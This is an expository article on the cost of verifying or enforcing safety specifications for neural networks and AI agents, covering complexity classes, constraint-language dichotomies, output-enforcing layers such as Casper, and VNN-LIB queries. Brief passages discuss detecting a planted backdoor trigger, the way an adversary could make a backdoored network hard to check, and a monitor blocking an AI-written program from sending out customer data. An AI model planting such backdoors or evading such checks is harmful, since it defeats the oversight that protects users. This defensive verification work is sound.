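# Expressive safety specifications and the cost of checking or enforcing them

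## Specifications, constraint languages and the cost of checking

A safety specification is a precise statement of what a system may and may not do. Engineers write one for a neural network or an AI agent so they can check that the system complies or force it to. Some specifications only bound a number, while others compare two decisions or cover everything a program could ever do. The more a specification language can express, the more work it generally takes to check a system against a specification written in it, and past some point no algorithm can check every system. Computer scientists call this the tradeoff between expressiveness and tractability. A problem is tractable if a computer can solve it in reasonable time even as the problem grows.

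### A loan-scoring network and four rules

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network reads the applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, together with a free field for a reference code. It returns a score, and the bank approves the loan if the score is 60 or more. The bank might want four rules:

- Range rule: for every valid application, the score lies between 0 and 100.
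- Income rule: if two applications differ only in income, the one with the higher income never gets the lower score.
- Free-field rule: no fixed entry in the free field forces approval whatever the rest of the form says.
- Data rule: the bank later lets an AI system write programs that process applications, and no program it writes ever sends customer data out.

Regulation imposes monotonicity constraints like the income rule on credit scoring, as Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. The free-field rule forbids a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody may have planted through the training data. The range and income rules use only "for all", but the free-field rule has the more complex form "for every entry there is an application that the network still rejects". A switch between "for all" and "there is" is called a quantifier alternation.

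Many of the exact results concern one simple kind of network, the feedforward ReLU network. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, describes it as a graph without cycles. Each node forms a weighted sum of the values that reach it and adds a constant, and a unit called ReLU turns the result x into max(0, x). A very small loan network shows what follows from this. Let s be income minus debt, in thousands, and let

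score = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 100).

If s is negative, both units output 0 and so does the network. Between 0 and 100, only the first unit is on, and the score equals s. Above 100, both units are on and the score stays at 100. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula. The difficulty is that n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations.

A constraint language for such a network is a fixed set of relations from which we can build specifications. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) uses the term in a strict sense, for relations between true-or-false values, and Schaefer's theorem separates the easy languages of this kind from the hard ones. The idea also applies to numbers. If the only relations available compare one score with a constant, the bank can state the range rule but not the income rule, which relates the scores of two applications.

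### Verifying and enforcing

Verification means deciding, before use, whether a system meets its specification on every input in a stated set. Enforcement means changing, blocking or restricting outputs so that the specification holds whatever the network produces. The two can require very different amounts of computation. To enforce the range rule, the bank replaces any score above 100 with 100 and any score below 0 with 0, which requires no knowledge of the network.

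This treatment doesn't suit the income rule, because a violation can never be detected from a single score. A wrapper around the network could return the highest score that the network gives to any income up to the applicant's own, with the rest of the form unchanged. Scores would then never fall as income rises, but the wrapper would have to run a search for every application. The bank could also choose an architecture that is monotone by construction, which Wurm considers reasonable given how much computation it takes to check an arbitrary trained network.

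A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it also approves every system that meets it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. A more useful sound verifier computes lower and upper bounds node by node. If s ranges from −100 to 200 in the small network above, the first unit lies between 0 and 200 and the second between 0 and 100, so their difference lies between −100 and 200. These bounds are correct but too loose to establish the range rule, so the verifier doesn't approve the network even though it meets the rule. A complete verifier would check the on-off cases one at a time and find that the difference is 0, s or 100, depending on the case.

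For systems that run over time, a safety property has the form "this never happens", and every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The data rule is a safety property because any customer data that leaves the bank does so at a particular moment. A monitor that understands the program's actions could block that step. A liveness property has the form "this eventually happens", for example "every applicant eventually gets an answer". No finite record can refute it, because the answer may still come later. Adding a ten-day deadline, which is often what people want anyway, turns it into a safety property.

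### How complexity theory grades the cost

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here is the network and the rule together. In the table, "short" means that the length grows no faster than a fixed power of that size.

| Class | Which questions belong to it | For someone waiting for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input's size. | Doubling the network multiplies the wait by a roughly constant factor. |
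| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. | Whoever holds the certificate can convince you quickly, but the search for it may take exponentially long. |
| co-NP | Every "no" has a short certificate, such as one application that breaks the rule. | A counterexample ends the wait at once, but if there is none you may wait while the program rules out every case. |
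| Polynomial hierarchy | "There is" and "for all" alternate a fixed number of times; NP and co-NP form the first level. | From the second level up, even a lucky guess leaves you with another hard question before you can trust it. |
| PSPACE | An algorithm needs only a modest amount of memory, with no limit on time. | The computer will not run out of memory, but the wait may grow exponentially. |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a certificate, which may be exponentially long. | Merely reading the evidence can take exponential time. |
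| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance correctly. | Any program that never errs will, on some instances, give up or keep you waiting forever. |

Researchers place a problem in this order by reduction, which quickly translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast method for B yields a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete verifier".

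Wurm's treatment of monotonicity gives a reduction that fits the loan network. It starts from a list of m clauses such as "a or b or not c". Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all is the standard NP-complete problem, and deciding that no choice does is co-NP-complete. Wurm builds a ReLU network that counts satisfied clauses and passes on a value g. This value is positive only if the inputs, rounded to 0 or 1, satisfy all m clauses, and it reaches 1 at any satisfying choice. Now let income t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, enter at the last unit only:

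score = max(0, g − t).

If no choice satisfies the clauses, g is 0 everywhere, so the score is always 0 and the income rule holds. If some choice satisfies them, the application that encodes that choice scores 1 at income 0 and 0 at income 1, which breaks the rule because a higher income lowers the score. A fast, exact checker for the income rule could therefore be used to decide quickly whether the clauses can be satisfied.

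For ReLU networks, checking either the range rule or the income rule is co-NP-complete. The range rule is closely related to reachability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some input can produce a forbidden output. The free-field rule is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. It holds only if no forcing entry exists, and Wurm proved that deciding whether there is one, written in a finite alphabet, is complete for the second level of the hierarchy. For arbitrary programs, the data rule is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

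Some of these verdicts depend on P and NP being different, and nobody has published a proof that they are. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) wrote on 25 November that the question was open and that most researchers believe the classes differ. Three days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated a solution as hypothetical. If P and NP were equal, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, so the range, income and free-field rules would all have polynomial-time checkers. NEXP-complete problems would still have no polynomial-time algorithms, and undecidable problems would remain undecidable.

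All these grades measure the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of each size, so they don't show how many of the networks people train are hard to check. Practical tools are useful when a network is easier to check than the worst case. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial on a widely used verifier, explains how the tool handles specifications that mix "and" with "or". The tool computes bounds much as in the example above, and when the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. Such a tool may finish quickly on one network and run out of time on another of the same size.

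### Where the tradeoff comes from

The idea is older than neural network verification and comes from knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores facts in a form from which a program can draw conclusions. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) asked how hard it is to decide whether a set of stored sentences implies another sentence. The problem is undecidable in first-order logic, which has "for all", "there is", "and", "or" and "not". Without "for all" and "there is", it is decidable but still co-NP-complete. An ordinary database is much less expressive. It holds only plain positive facts, so a program can answer questions by looking up and counting, but it cannot record incomplete knowledge, such as that Bill or George is Sue's parent when it isn't known which.

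Unresolved either-or statements take a lot of computation to reason about because a reasoner may have to go through the combinations of their alternatives. In a set of lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) show that n either-or statements about equations give 2ⁿ cases, so 30 of them mean about a billion systems of equations to solve. A ReLU unit is an either-or of the same kind because it is either on or off.

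Brachman and Levesque's best-known example of how small a change can matter comes from *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), which studies a language for describing kinds of things. The language has four operators. AND joins descriptions, ALL restricts every filler of a role ("all children are doctors"), SOME requires that a role have a filler, and RESTR narrows the role itself ("child who is male", or son). The program has to decide subsumption, which means deciding whether everything that fits one description necessarily fits another.

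Without RESTR this is easy. The program flattens nested ANDs, gathers all the ALL conditions on the same role, and then looks for a match for each part of the more general description among the parts of the more specific one. The time grows with the square of the length. This method fails with RESTR because the program may have to combine conditions. For example, if all of a person's children are rich and all of their rich children are doctors, then all of their children are doctors, but neither condition implies this alone. Brachman and Levesque showed by reduction from propositional logic that such combinations can encode any co-NP problem. Intuition is a poor guide to which additions make the problem hard, since the easy language stayed easy when they added both "at least n" and chains of roles such as "child of a child".

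Levesque and Brachman recommended restricting the language, though they called even that a "pseudo-solution". Their example was a robot that must find out whether it is raining before it can act. If the reasoning service gets stuck on that question, the robot stops. A good average speed does not solve this problem, because nobody can characterise an average question. The restrictions had to be severe to keep reasoning tractable. Nebel (1988) proved that complete reasoning was intractable for BACK, a working system of this family, and his result also covered KANDOR, which researchers had conjectured to be tractable.

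### The burden on the user

In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) objected that restricting a language shifts the difficulty to its users. Users who need a concept the language cannot express must invent a workaround outside it, and different users invent different ones. Two medical programs, XPLAIN and ABEL, originally shared a notion of cause and some of their software. When developers rebuilt them in the restricted language NIKL, each team improvised its own encoding of causes, and the programs were no longer compatible. The system could classify fewer than a third of the concepts in the rebuilt ABEL. Doyle and Patil's examples of inexpressible concepts include the progressive tax schedule, in which the rate never falls as income rises. This has the same form as the bank's income rule.

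They also rejected the worst case as a standard for judging designs, because a user can interrupt a slow computation. They argued that a designer should weigh the expected value of answers against the resources needed to compute them. They allowed that worst-case design may suit exceptionally critical applications where a late answer has horrible consequences.

That concession gives some support to defenders of restricted languages, because some safety checks, such as one that must finish before an agent's next action, resemble the robot's question about the rain. Another argument for restricted languages does not depend on urgency. Whoever supplies a network with a planted backdoor has a strong incentive to make it a hard instance, so the average difficulty over honest networks is the wrong measure. But for a check that runs once, overnight, before a bank deploys a network, Doyle and Patil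 seem to have the stronger argument. A late answer delays the bank by a few days, whereas a language that cannot express the income rule leaves that rule unchecked.

Restricting the language is only one way to make reasoning faster. Patel-Schneider (1986), in *A Four-Valued Semantics for Frame-Based Description Languages*, kept an expressive language but weakened its logic, so that fewer conclusions count as valid and a program can find them all in reasonable time. Doyle and Patil wanted systems to tolerate incomplete reasoning. Levesque and Brachman had disliked incomplete reasoning because it makes it hard to specify what answer the user will get. This objection is weaker in safety verification, provided the verifier is sound. The bank can state the income rule in full, set a time limit, and reject any network for which the verifier has no answer by then. It will reject some networks that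 obey the rule. How many depends on the verifier and the networks, and can't be determined from the problem's complexity class.

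## Rules on a classifier's labels

Enforcement is easiest to study in a classifier that gives each input several labels. An image network may score "cat", "animal" and "outdoors" separately, and nothing in its architecture stops it from returning "cat" without "animal". An engineer can add a final layer that reads the scores and returns only label sets that obey a written list of rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) mentions a clinical system that must never recommend two medicines with a known contraindication. With such a layer, nobody has to verify the network itself, which can be hard even when the rule is simple. Similar layers make generated text follow a grammar.

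How much computation the layer needs depends on the rules and on whether it must find any allowed label set, the allowed set with the highest score, or the total probability of all allowed sets. With n labels there are 2ⁿ label sets, so listing them all becomes impractical at a few dozen labels. Real datasets have many more. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) point out in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* that ImageNet, a standard image dataset, has 1,000 labels, or 1,860 with parent categories. They add that most papers on such layers use toy datasets, which are too small for the amount of computation to become a problem.

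### Finding any allowed label set

In 1978 Schaefer determined which constraint languages make it easy to find an allowed label set when each label is either on or off. The engineer may apply each relation in the language to any labels, as often as needed. If one of the six classes below contains all the relations, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an allowed label set or reports that none exists. For every other language, deciding whether an allowed set exists is NP-complete.

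| Class | What every rule has in common | Example | How to find an allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-off | Switching every label off satisfies it. | "Fire" and "indoors" together imply "fireplace" or "emergency". | Return the empty set. |
| All-on | Switching every label on satisfies it. | At least one of "person", "animal" and "object" applies. | Return every label. |
| Two-label | It splits into conditions on at most two labels each. | "Indoors" and "outdoors" never apply together. | Try a value for one label and follow the consequences. |
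| Horn | It splits into either-or conditions with at most one label un-negated. | "Wheel" and "handlebar" together imply "bicycle". | Start with no labels and add those that the rules force. |
| Dual-Horn | It splits into either-or conditions with at most one label negated. | "Vehicle" implies "car", "bus" or "truck". | Start with all labels and remove those that the rules exclude. |
| Affine | It is a set of odd-or-even equations. | An even number of the lamps in this row are lit. | Solve the equations by elimination. |

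An engineer has to assess the rules together, because rules that are easy separately can be hard in combination. Finding an allowed label set is easy if every rule has the form "at least one of these three labels applies", or if every rule has the form "these three labels never all apply together". If the language contains both forms, the problem is NP-complete. Such a language is in none of the six tractable classes, because the empty set breaks the first form, the full set breaks the second, and the remaining four classes each exclude at least one of the two forms.

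### Polymorphisms and labels with more than two values

The six classes have a common explanation based on polymorphisms. A polymorphism of a language is an operation that combines allowed outputs, label by label, into another allowed output. It must do this for every relation in the language.

The operation AND takes two sets of labels and keeps only the labels that are in both. It is a polymorphism of the rule that "wheel" and "handlebar" together imply "bicycle". If two sets obey this rule and their overlap contains "wheel" and "handlebar", then both sets contain those labels and therefore "bicycle", so the overlap contains "bicycle" too. AND isn't a polymorphism of "at least one of A, B and C", since {A} and {B} are both allowed but their overlap is empty.

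Each of Schaefer's six classes has its own operation. The all-off class has the constant "off", and the all-on class has the constant "on". Horn rules have AND, while dual-Horn rules have OR. Two-label rules have the majority vote of three sets, and affine rules have the operation that switches a label on if exactly one or all three of three sets contain it. A language is easy exactly when at least one of these operations is a polymorphism of every relation in it.

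Labels may also take more than two values, such as a colour. Feder and Vardi conjectured in 1998 that every constraint language over a finite set of values is either easy or NP-complete. Bulatov and Zhuk proved it separately in 2017, as Gaysin (2024), in *Proof complexity of universal algebra in a CSP dichotomy proof*, recounts. Zhuk's paper, *A Proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture* (2017), gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every language that has a weak near-unanimity polymorphism. This is an operation f for which the position of a single dissenting value makes no difference:

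f(y, x, …, x) = f(x, y, x, …, x) = … = f(x, …, x, y).

All six of Schaefer's operations satisfy this equation. If a language has no such polymorphism, finding an allowed output is NP-complete. The difficulty can depend on the number of values. For example, colouring regions so that neighbours differ is easy with two colours but NP-complete with three. If P and NP differ, NP contains problems that are neither in P nor NP-complete, but no constraint language over a finite set of values produces one.

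The dichotomy matters less for a classifier than it seems to, because the rules usually stay the same from one image to the next. An engineer could search once for an allowed label set, however long that takes, and build a layer that returns it for every image. This layer would never break a rule, but it would be useless because it ignores the network's scores.

### Finding the highest-scoring label set

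Suppose the network gives label i a probability pᵢ and treats the labels as independent. The natural score for a label is its log-odds, log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), which is positive when the label is more likely than not. The most probable allowed label set is then the one whose labels have the highest total score.

Suppose five labels, A to E, are arranged in a ring, and a rule forbids choosing two neighbours. Of the 32 label sets, 11 are allowed: the empty set, the five single labels and the five pairs of labels that aren't neighbours. The scores are A 4, B 1, C 1, D 3 and E 5. A greedy layer takes E first because it has the highest score, which excludes A and D. It can then add B or C but not both, for a total of 6. The best allowed set is A and D, with a total of 7.

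Greedy choice loses little here, but in other cases it can lose almost all of the achievable score. If one label with score 5 excludes a hundred labels that score 4 each and don't exclude each other, the greedy layer returns a total score of 5 when 400 was possible.

With five labels, a program can try every set. For an arbitrary pattern of exclusions, the task is the maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard. It requires choosing vertices of a graph, no two of them joined by an edge, with the highest total weight. The rule "these two labels never apply together" is nevertheless in three of Schaefer's easy classes (all-off, two-label and Horn), and the empty set always satisfies it. The best output can therefore be hard to find even when the constraint language is easy.

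Khanna, Sudan, Trevisan and Williamson (2000) drew the corresponding boundary for nonnegative scores. Finding the best output is easy for all-on rules, dual-Horn rules, and rules that make two labels always equal or always opposite, and it is NP-hard for every other language. Dual-Horn rules are easy because the union of two allowed sets is also allowed. If any set is allowed, one allowed set therefore contains all the others, and no other allowed set scores higher when scores are nonnegative. This argument fails once some scores are negative, because the largest set then includes labels that the network scores as unlikely.

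Implications between single labels, such as "cat implies animal", stay easy even with negative scores. Ledaguenel and colleagues use a standard reduction to minimum cut, which works like a system of pipes:

- A source feeds each label that has a positive score, through a pipe whose capacity equals the score.
- Each label with a negative score drains into a sink, through a pipe whose capacity equals the size of the score.
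- Each implication is a pipe of unlimited capacity from "cat" to "animal".

A cut removes pipes until nothing can flow from source to sink, and the layer returns the labels still on the source's side. The pipe from "cat" to "animal" has unlimited capacity, so no finite cut can remove it, and "cat" never appears without "animal". The total capacity of the removed pipes equals the positive scores given up plus the sizes of the negative scores accepted, so the cut with the smallest capacity gives the best label set. If "cat" scores 3 and "animal" scores −1, keeping both labels requires a cut of capacity 1 and dropping both requires a cut of capacity 3, so the layer keeps them. If "animal" scores −4 instead, the layer drops both. Fast algorithms for finding a minimum cut have existed for decades.

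### Summing over all allowed label sets

A probabilistic layer gives every allowed label set a probability, rather than finding only the best set. Each probability is conditional on the rules holding, so the layer must divide by the total probability of all allowed sets. In the ring, if the scores are natural log-odds, each allowed set has a weight of e raised to its score, and the 11 weights add up to about 2,336. The set {A, D} has weight e⁷, or about 1,097, so its probability is 1,097/2,336, or 47 per cent. The greedy answer {E, B} gets 17 per cent. Engineers use these probabilities mainly in training, to reward the network for putting probability on allowed outputs.

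If every label has probability one half, the sum reduces to counting the allowed sets. Creignou and Hermann proved in 1996 that among on-off languages, this counting is easy only for affine ones, whose rules are odd-or-even equations. A system of these equations in n labels has either no solutions or 2ⁿ⁻ʳ solutions, where r is the number of independent equations. For every other on-off language, counting is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting the certificates of an NP problem. #P-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably much harder.

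Even affine rules can be hard when sets of labels have unequal probabilities. If an algorithm could compute the sum quickly for any probabilities, you could give every label the same probability p, compute the sum for n + 1 different values of p, and solve for the number of allowed sets of each size. But Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg showed in 1978 that deciding whether an affine rule allows any set of a given size is NP-complete. A probabilistic layer therefore needs a stronger condition than Creignou and Hermann's.

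Ledaguenel and colleagues mapped these boundaries for the kinds of rule common in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. The table shows their results for finding the best set and computing the sum, alongside the simpler task of finding any allowed set.

| Rules | Any allowed set | Best set | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications in any pattern | Easy | Easy | Hard |
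| Implications that form a tree | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Implications and exclusions in any pattern | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| A tree of categories in which unrelated categories exclude each other | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| At most, at least or exactly k labels | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Matching: no item belongs to two chosen pairs | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| The labels form a route that visits no place twice | Easy | Hard | Hard |
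| The same, on a map without loops | Easy | Easy | Easy |

Adding rules can make the task harder or easier. With implications alone, it is a minimum-cut problem, and adding exclusions can make it NP-hard. But if the categories form a tree and all unrelated categories exclude each other, the only allowed label sets are the empty set and each category with its ancestors ("cat, mammal, animal"). That leaves n + 1 sets for n categories, and a program can list them all.

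Matching rules show most clearly that finding the best output can be easier than summing over all allowed outputs. Each label stands for a possible pair, such as a worker and a task, and no worker or task may appear in two chosen pairs. After the layer discards all pairs with negative scores, Edmonds' matching algorithm finds the best set in polynomial time. An engineer can therefore enforce matching rules on a trained network, but can't efficiently train the network on exact probabilities given the rules. Those probabilities require a sum over all matchings, which is at least as hard as counting them, and counting the matchings of a graph is #P-complete.

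It may still be possible to estimate the sum well. In 1989, Jerrum and Sinclair found a fast randomised algorithm that approximates the number of matchings. Until October 2026, no such algorithm was known for general graphs under the stricter rule that every item must have a partner. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for this case among the AI-generated results that OpenAI had just released.

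Because the rules stay fixed while the scores change, many systems compile the rules in advance into a circuit of AND and OR nodes in which the branches of an AND never share a label. A single pass through the circuit then finds the best set for any scores. If the branches of each OR also never allow the same set, a pass gives the sum too. But the circuit may be enormous. For matching on a k × k grid, Ledaguenel and colleagues proved that every such circuit grows exponentially with k. Edmonds' algorithm easily finds the best matching on the same grid, so the best set can be easy to find even when the rules are impractical to compile.

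### Casper

Until recently, layers that guaranteed outputs would follow the rules tended to run out of time on large problems, while faster methods approximated the rules and gave up the guarantee. Konathala and colleagues designed Casper to avoid this choice by giving up the search for the highest-scoring output.

Casper handles the labels one at a time, in an order the engineer specifies. A label may have several possible values, such as colours. For each label, Casper finds the values that the rules permit, given the values already chosen for earlier labels. If the network's most probable value is among them, the layer doesn't change the prediction. Otherwise, it picks the permitted value with the highest probability and shifts the probabilities just enough to make that value the most probable.

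Suppose the rule demands yellow, and the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, Casper raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the colour at 0.5 to 0.395, and leaves the third at 0.2. The adjusted probabilities let the network learn through the layer during training. Casper computes them with a quick formula that sometimes moves them further than necessary. Konathala and colleagues proved that this extra movement never changes which value the layer chooses.

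Choosing values one by one could leave a label with no allowed value. Suppose the rules are "cat implies indoors" and "tractor implies not indoors", and the layer handles "indoors" last. If it accepts both "cat" and "tractor", neither value of "indoors" is possible. Casper prevents this with a compilation step that runs once, before any image arrives. It goes through the labels from last to first, and whenever rules conflict over a label, it derives a new rule about the earlier labels. Here the new rule is "never both cat and tractor". After this step, every partial choice that obeys the compiled rules can be extended to a complete allowed output. Casper's output obeys the rules for any network and any order of labels, as long as some output satisfies the rules.

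The theorem's guarantee holds for any label order the engineer chooses, but it doesn't cover the quality of the score, which depends on that order. In the ring above, all five scores are positive, so the network alone would switch on every label. If Casper takes the labels in the order A to E, it accepts only A and C, for a total of 5. If it takes A and D first, it finds the optimum of 7.

In terms of the three tasks, Casper only ever asks whether an allowed completion exists, which is Schaefer's question with some labels already fixed. Fixing labels rules out the trick of switching everything off or on, but the other four classes remain easy. Casper's general-purpose compilation doesn't exploit this. With r rules, n labels and at most k values per label, it takes time proportional to

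(r + n) · k^(w+1),

where w is the largest number of earlier labels linked to any one label, counting the links that compilation may add. The ring has w = 2. For densely linked rules, the cost grows exponentially. Since compilation also detects whether the rules contradict each other, no method could keep it fast for all rules unless P equals NP.

Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on three tasks and stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. In the Warcraft task, a network receives a picture of a terrain map and must return the path with the lowest total weight from one corner to the opposite one. The table gives the percentage of maps for which each method returned a valid path, and the percentage for which it returned a lowest-weight path. CCN+ is an earlier layer that also guarantees its output follows the rules.

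| Method | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: cheapest | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| Casper, in training and use | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| Casper, added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| Casper, removed after training | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

An engineer can evidently add the layer to an existing network and get nearly the full benefit. Removing the layer after training loses almost all of that benefit, so the network itself had hardly learned the rules. On the larger maps, every path was valid, but only about one in eight had the lowest total weight.

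The path rule in this test was also looser than the one in the complexity map, which forbids visiting any place twice and makes finding the best route NP-hard. Casper enforced a step-by-step rule that also permits walks that return to a cell, and the researchers removed the loops before scoring. The weaker rule was enough because a walk with its loops removed is still a valid path.

In a second task, the network reads n handwritten digits and returns their sum, and the rule is that the digits and the sum must agree. Of the methods with a guarantee, only Casper handled more than two digits, and it reached 1,024. With that many digits, one pass through the training data took 240 seconds, about as long as with CTSketch, a fast approximate method. An output can satisfy the rule and still contain misread digits. A network that reads 99.5 per cent of digits correctly would read all 1,024 correctly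 only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

On the third task, Sudoku, Casper raised the share of correctly completed boards to 66 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the best competing method. But it enforced the no-duplicates rule separately in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A correction in a row can create a duplicate in a column, so the theorem doesn't seem to cover the board as a whole. The compilation bound would explain why the researchers didn't treat the board as one set of rules. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so w is at least 20 for the last cell in any order, and with nine values per cell the bound exceeds 10²⁰ steps.

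### Meeting as many rules as possible

Sometimes no label set obeys every rule, or an engineer would accept a few violations in return for a better fit to the scores. The layer should then satisfy as many rules as possible, which can be hard even when the rule language is very simple. Suppose each rule requires exactly one of two labels to apply. A program can check whether all the rules can hold together just by picking a value for one label and following the consequences. But satisfying as many of them as possible is Max-Cut, an NP-hard problem.

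If this rule applies to every pair of neighbours in the ring of five, on and off have to alternate, which is impossible in an odd ring. The best label set satisfies four of the five rules. An approximation method called semidefinite programming first replaces each label with an arrow of length 1. Each rule scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its two arrows, so opposite arrows score 1 and identical arrows score 0. A computer can find the best arrangement of arrows in polynomial time. In the ring, that arrangement places neighbouring arrows 144 degrees apart, so each rule scores about 0.905, for a total of 4.52.

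To convert the arrows back into labels, the program draws a random line through the centre and switches on the labels whose arrows lie on one side. The line separates two neighbours with probability 144/180, or 0.8, so on average it satisfies four rules, which is the optimum. Goemans and Williamson showed that this method always satisfies, on average, at least 0.878 of the largest possible number of rules.

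*Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?* (Raghavendra, 2008) extends this result to every constraint language over a fixed finite set of values. A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) involves choosing values under rules from such a language. The paper gives one polynomial-time algorithm for all these problems, based on a single kind of semidefinite program. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better approximation ratio, apart from an arbitrarily small error. The theorem also covers payoffs between −1 and 1, so a designer can combine the network's scores with the rules in one total.

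For the ring, the semidefinite program gives 90.5 per cent, but at most 80 per cent of the rules can hold. Raghavendra's proof uses such a gap to build large instances of the same problem. Under the conjecture, it is then NP-hard to distinguish instances in which nearly 90.5 per cent of the rules can hold from those in which barely more than 80 per cent can.

Khot's conjecture concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = c modulo a number p. These are called "unique" because the value of one variable determines the value of the other. Deciding whether all the equations can hold at once is easy, because one can try each value for one variable and work out the rest. Khot conjectured that, for large enough p, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can hold from systems in which almost none can. By 2018, Khot, Minzer and Safra had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish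 systems in which almost half the equations can hold from systems in which almost none can, as *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the full conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes it as a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, the problem of satisfying clauses of three literals each, to Unique Games. Such reductions encode solutions so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few values. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson describes a talk by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on the proof. She explained where earlier attempts with two standard codes got stuck and how a new tree-based code avoids their limitations.

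The proof removes the main condition on Raghavendra's theorem, so his algorithm is now the best possible unless P equals NP. Aaronson also quotes Moshkovitz on direct proofs in the same release, which establish the optimal hardness results for Max-Cut and all CSPs without using Unique Games. An engineer who wants a better worst-case guarantee than semidefinite programming provides must therefore restrict the rules further or accept more than polynomial time. The algorithm's practical value is less certain, because its running time includes a constant that depends on the language and the permitted error. Raghavendra's method tries every function from a long list, which suggests that this constant could be huge.

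Raghavendra's theorem assumes that every rule may be broken for a penalty, so it does not cover rules that must always hold. When such rules exclude pairs of labels, a layer must reject at least one label from each pair, so the rejected labels form a vertex cover of the graph of exclusions. If the engineer measures the total score of the rejected labels, simple algorithms can keep it within twice the minimum, and another proof in the OpenAI release shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P equals NP. If the engineer instead measures the total score of the labels that the layer keeps, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum unless P equals NP.

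## Linear input-output rules for a ReLU network

A final layer can correct a label set because the output alone shows whether the set breaks a rule. Engineers may instead want to know, before they use a trained network, whether it obeys a rule on every input. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers trained 45 neural networks to replace a very large lookup table. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the yearly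 contest between verification tools.

One of the original ten rules for these networks is that if the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500. A wrapper could enforce this by capping the score under those conditions, however complicated the network. But the advisory depends on how the five scores compare, so capping one of them can change it. A violation also suggests that the network approximates the table badly in that region, which engineers would want to know before anyone relies on it.

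### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

Most verifiers read rules in a standard format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the rule. For the rule above, its main lines are:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.6))     ; distance at least 55,948 feet
(assert (>= X3 0.45))    ; own speed at least 1,145 feet per second
(assert (<= X4 -0.45))   ; intruder's speed at most 60 feet per second
(assert (>= Y0 3.991))   ; "clear of conflict" scores at least 1,500
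```

X0 to X4 are the inputs and Y0 is the first output, all rescaled to the small numbers the network uses. The full query also sets a lower and an upper bound on each input. If no input satisfies every line, the rule holds for the network.

Version 1.0 of the format combines comparisons with "and" and "or", but it assumes a single network that runs once. It therefore can't directly state the bank's income rule, which compares two runs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to merge two copies of the network into one larger model. The paper objects that a verifier then can't share bounds between the copies, and that the model it checks isn't the one people deploy. Other users built parts of their rules into the network. In a competition benchmark about power grids, the network contains the sines and cosines that the rule needs, because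 the format had none. Doyle and Patil complained of workarounds like these.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in May 2026, lets a query declare several networks or several copies of one, and refer to hidden units. It also has a formal semantics, so each query has one mathematical meaning. Queries still contain no quantifiers apart from the implicit "there is an input". The new grammar allows a query to multiply two variables, but such a rule is no longer linear, and the results below do not cover it.

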